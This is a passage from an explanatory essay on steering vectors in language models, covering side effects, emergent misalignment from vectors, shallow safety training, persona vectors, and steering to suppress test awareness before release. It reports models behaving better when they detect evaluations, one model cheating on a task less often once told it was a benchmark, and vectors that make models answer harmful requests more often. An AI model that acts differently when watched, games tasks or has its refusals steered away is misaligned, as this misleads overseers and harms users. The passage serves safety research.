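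Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argued that the hidden safeguard conflicted with Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. The constitution asks Claude to be open about any way it isn't helping fully. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic withdrew the safeguard within 48 hours, after strong criticism. Users whose requests trigger the classifier now see that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, is answering instead. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the revision. The original card listed steering as one of several methods, so it doesn't establish that a steering vector ever altered a customer's answer.

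### What a direction misses and what else it moves

Steering vectors, like word lists and classifiers, can miss what they are meant to catch. They also often affect behaviour that nobody meant to change.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured these side effects with 17 datasets, covering subjects from bias and hallucination to political views. They applied five steering methods to three instruction-tuned models with two to eight billion parameters. Each time, they steered one behaviour and calculated how far the scores moved on the n datasets that measured something else:

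entanglement = √[(1/n) · Σ (score after steering − score before)²]

If steering moves four unrelated scores by 0, 0, 3 and 9 points, the entanglement is 4.7.

Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average. The largest changes were in social behaviour, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations, and in moral and political judgement, where they exceeded 10% in Llama 3.1 8B. A developer who checked only reasoning would have missed most of the side effects.

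The trade-off depended heavily on the target. The intended improvement was larger than the entanglement in 13 of 15 combinations of method and model when the aim was to reduce bias, but in only two when the aim was to reduce hallucination. The side effects were also hard to predict. Steering against one type of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Conditional steering, which is meant to limit such effects, still left Llama more biased and more likely to answer harmful requests.

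#### Vectors from narrowly trained models

A steering vector can also reproduce the side effects of training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues tested whether a steering vector could cause the same effect without changing the model's weights.

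They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, then ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same 6,000 programming requests. The average difference in activations became the steering vector, which they added to the original model. They tested the result on two standard collections of harmful requests and used a language model to count the answers that were both harmful and coherent. The table shows the results on one collection, StrongREJECT, for four of the six models:

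| | Original model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original model with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

The steered version of all six models gave the most harmful answers on both collections. Vectors from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice had similar effects. Vectors from models trained on secure code did not, so the effect comes from something specific to the harmful training rather than from fine-tuning in general.

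The size of the effect depends on the settings. In a separate test of Qwen 3.5 27B, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.3% with weak steering to 37.4% with moderate steering. It fell to zero at the highest strength, but only because the text broke down, leaving just 4 of 313 answers coherent. At the strength used for the table, the share was 12.8% in this test, compared with 23.3% in the table.

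Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can be more dangerous than the fine-tuning it comes from. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they scaled up the average difference before adding it, which shifted the steered model further than fine-tuning had. Their tests also measure something narrower than emergent misalignment. Both collections consist of harmful requests, so a high score shows that the model refuses less often. They explain that a model with emergent misalignment may still refuse such requests but misbehave in open conversation.

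Earlier work by Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) is closer to the original phenomenon. They found that vectors for making a model write vulnerable code could also make it give harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, a summary of that work, reports that a vector trained on one example could affect whether a model refuses or invents false information across many inputs.

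If a product uses steering, testing the model's weights alone is not enough. Cao and colleagues recommend testing the model with its steering switched on.

### Fine-tuning can leave tendencies behind too

Defenders of inference-time control can reply that fine-tuning may not remove a tendency either. Training changes how likely a response is in the contexts it covers, but it can leave intact whatever produced the old response.

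Safety training is the best-studied example. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) compared base and safety-trained versions of Gemma and Llama 2 and found that the training often had most of its effect on the first few tokens of a response.

As a simplified example, suppose safety training raises the probability that a base model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal from 5% to 99%, but leaves the probabilities of all later tokens, given the opening, unchanged. Every harmful answer becomes 95 times less probable, because the probability of a compliant opening falls from 95% to 1%. But a response that opens without a refusal still continues as the base model would have continued it.

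The model may still represent the harm in what it is writing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found little of this information in the activations at the response's own tokens. But when it inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at different points in a response, a simple classifier could use the activations there to separate harmful responses from harmless ones. The separation was clearer in longer responses, so the information was present deep into a harmful answer even though it had not stopped the model from writing it.

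Newer training methods suppress unsafe tokens further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with a version that proceeds in stages. It measured how strongly each method suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe responses, up to position 128. Total suppression was about three times as large with staged training. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 9.0 with staged training, compared with 3.3 with standard training.

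The figure of 3.3 suggests that standard training had some effect on later tokens too, so shallowness is a matter of degree. The unsafe responses came from the same kind of data as the training examples, so the gain might be smaller on other data. Still, the result suggests that safety is shallow because of how developers have trained models, not because of a limit on what changing the weights can do.

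### Persona vectors

Steering can also influence what a model learns. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy, hallucination or "evil". Their method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. As Lambert explains, a strong language model turns the description into pairs of system prompts, one that encourages the trait and one that discourages it. The target model answers questions under both prompts, and the vector is the difference between its average activations in the two sets of answers.

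One use is monitoring. After the model reads a prompt and before it starts writing, the component of its activations along the vector predicts how strongly its response will show the trait. Developers can use a similar measurement to screen training data, by flagging examples whose activations lie further along the trait direction than those of the model's own responses. This catches some examples that text-only filters miss. Monitoring doesn't change the output, so it doesn't reduce fluency, but it covers only traits for which someone has made a vector.

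The second use is ordinary steering, which subtracts the vector during generation to suppress the trait. The third is preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

#### Steering during training

Adding an unwanted trait with a steering vector during training can prevent the model from learning the trait, because training changes the weights only as far as needed to fit the data. If the vector already supplies the trait, the weights need to change less to produce it.

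Suppose that a single number measures the trait. The original model is at 1, and the training data fits best at 4:

| Amount added during training | Change the weights learn | Trait level after removing the vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3 | 4 |
| 2 | +1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | −2 | −1 |

Real training is more complicated, but the last row fits one of Chen and Arditi's results. When they used preventative steering with harmless medical data, sycophancy and hallucination fell to almost zero, below the original model's level. Accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, hardly changed.

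In the experiment with new facts, preventative steering, which is applied during training, also returned hallucination to its original level. It left accuracy on the facts at 79%, compared with 37% for steering during generation. Steering during generation also lowered MMLU accuracy substantially, while steering during training did not. The experiment used one model and steered at every layer, which may have made steering during generation more damaging than necessary.

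#### An audit of the side effects

Tests of general knowledge measure only part of what steering does to a model. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) also measured refusal in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged either sycophancy or hallucination, and added the vector for the same trait at one layer during training. The table shows the results for hallucination. "Harmful requests answered" is the share of requests in HarmBench, a standard test, that got harmful content from the model.

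| | Harmful requests answered, no steering | Harmful requests answered, strongest steering | Hallucination score, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector changed refusal much more than hallucination, its intended target. MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points in any series of tests and the text stayed coherent, so the usual checks would not have revealed the change.

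Here the side effect made the models safer, probably because the vector counteracted damage from the training data. Without steering, Llama answered 61% of harmful requests after training on the hallucination data but only 8% after training on the sycophancy data. This also supports the reply about fine-tuning, since learning something else seems to have weakened the model's trained refusals.

Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, and their direction depended on the safety test. In the larger Qwen model, the score for harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 67% to 61%, while compliance with unsafe prompts on another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

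Preventative steering also suppressed the traits less than Chen and Arditi's results would suggest. Fine-tuning had raised trait scores to 89–100%, and even the strongest steering left the hallucination scores at 70% or above. Steering at one layer instead of all of them may explain the difference, though the training data differed too.

Tang and colleagues also steered the original models during generation. This brought trait scores below 6% and kept coherence above 89%, except for hallucination in Llama, where coherence fell to 40%. These models had not gone through the harmful fine-tuning and had much weaker traits to begin with, so the results don't show which method would work better on the same model.

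### Steering as a test before release

Developers also use steering to investigate models before release. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than with real users. To check for this, Anthropic finds directions that represent being tested, suppresses them and runs the tests again.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reported "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior" under this kind of steering. The model cooperated more with misuse and harmful system prompts, while most other results changed little. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern, with limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Mythos Preview misbehaved less with steering than Opus 4.6 did without it. However, suppressing the same kind of representation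 increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models.

One possible explanation for an increase in misbehaviour is that the model had been behaving well because it recognised the test, in which case the ordinary results are too optimistic. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic suggested another possibility, that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. The model would then make the same check with real users, and the ordinary results would be accurate.

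Steering itself, whatever the vector, could also explain why Opus 4.6 cooperated more with misuse. Cao and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which even random vectors made models more willing to answer harmful requests. Comparing the result with the effect of unrelated vectors of the same size would help separate these explanations.

A test that finds no change is also hard to interpret, because the steering may not have worked. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic found that steering made Opus 4.6 say less often that it was being tested, but had little effect on its unspoken awareness of being tested.

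Steering can also test other influences on behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Such tests help developers look for causes that don't appear in the model's written reasoning.

The problem is more pressing in the most recent models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined the November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour tests, the model's internal states suggested that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema found that the card gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

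A simple outside experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The experiment also changed the prompt instead of the activations, so it doesn't show what happens inside the model.

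Steering may become less useful for these tests as models improve. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* points out that Llama 3.3 70B, released in 2024, sometimes interrupted itself and returned to the question when researchers steered it towards an irrelevant subject. If a stronger model could also recover from steering that suppresses its sense of being tested, the test could fail without the developer noticing. But recovering from an obvious change of subject is probably easier, and the Llama experiment doesn't show that current models can recover from this kind of suppression.
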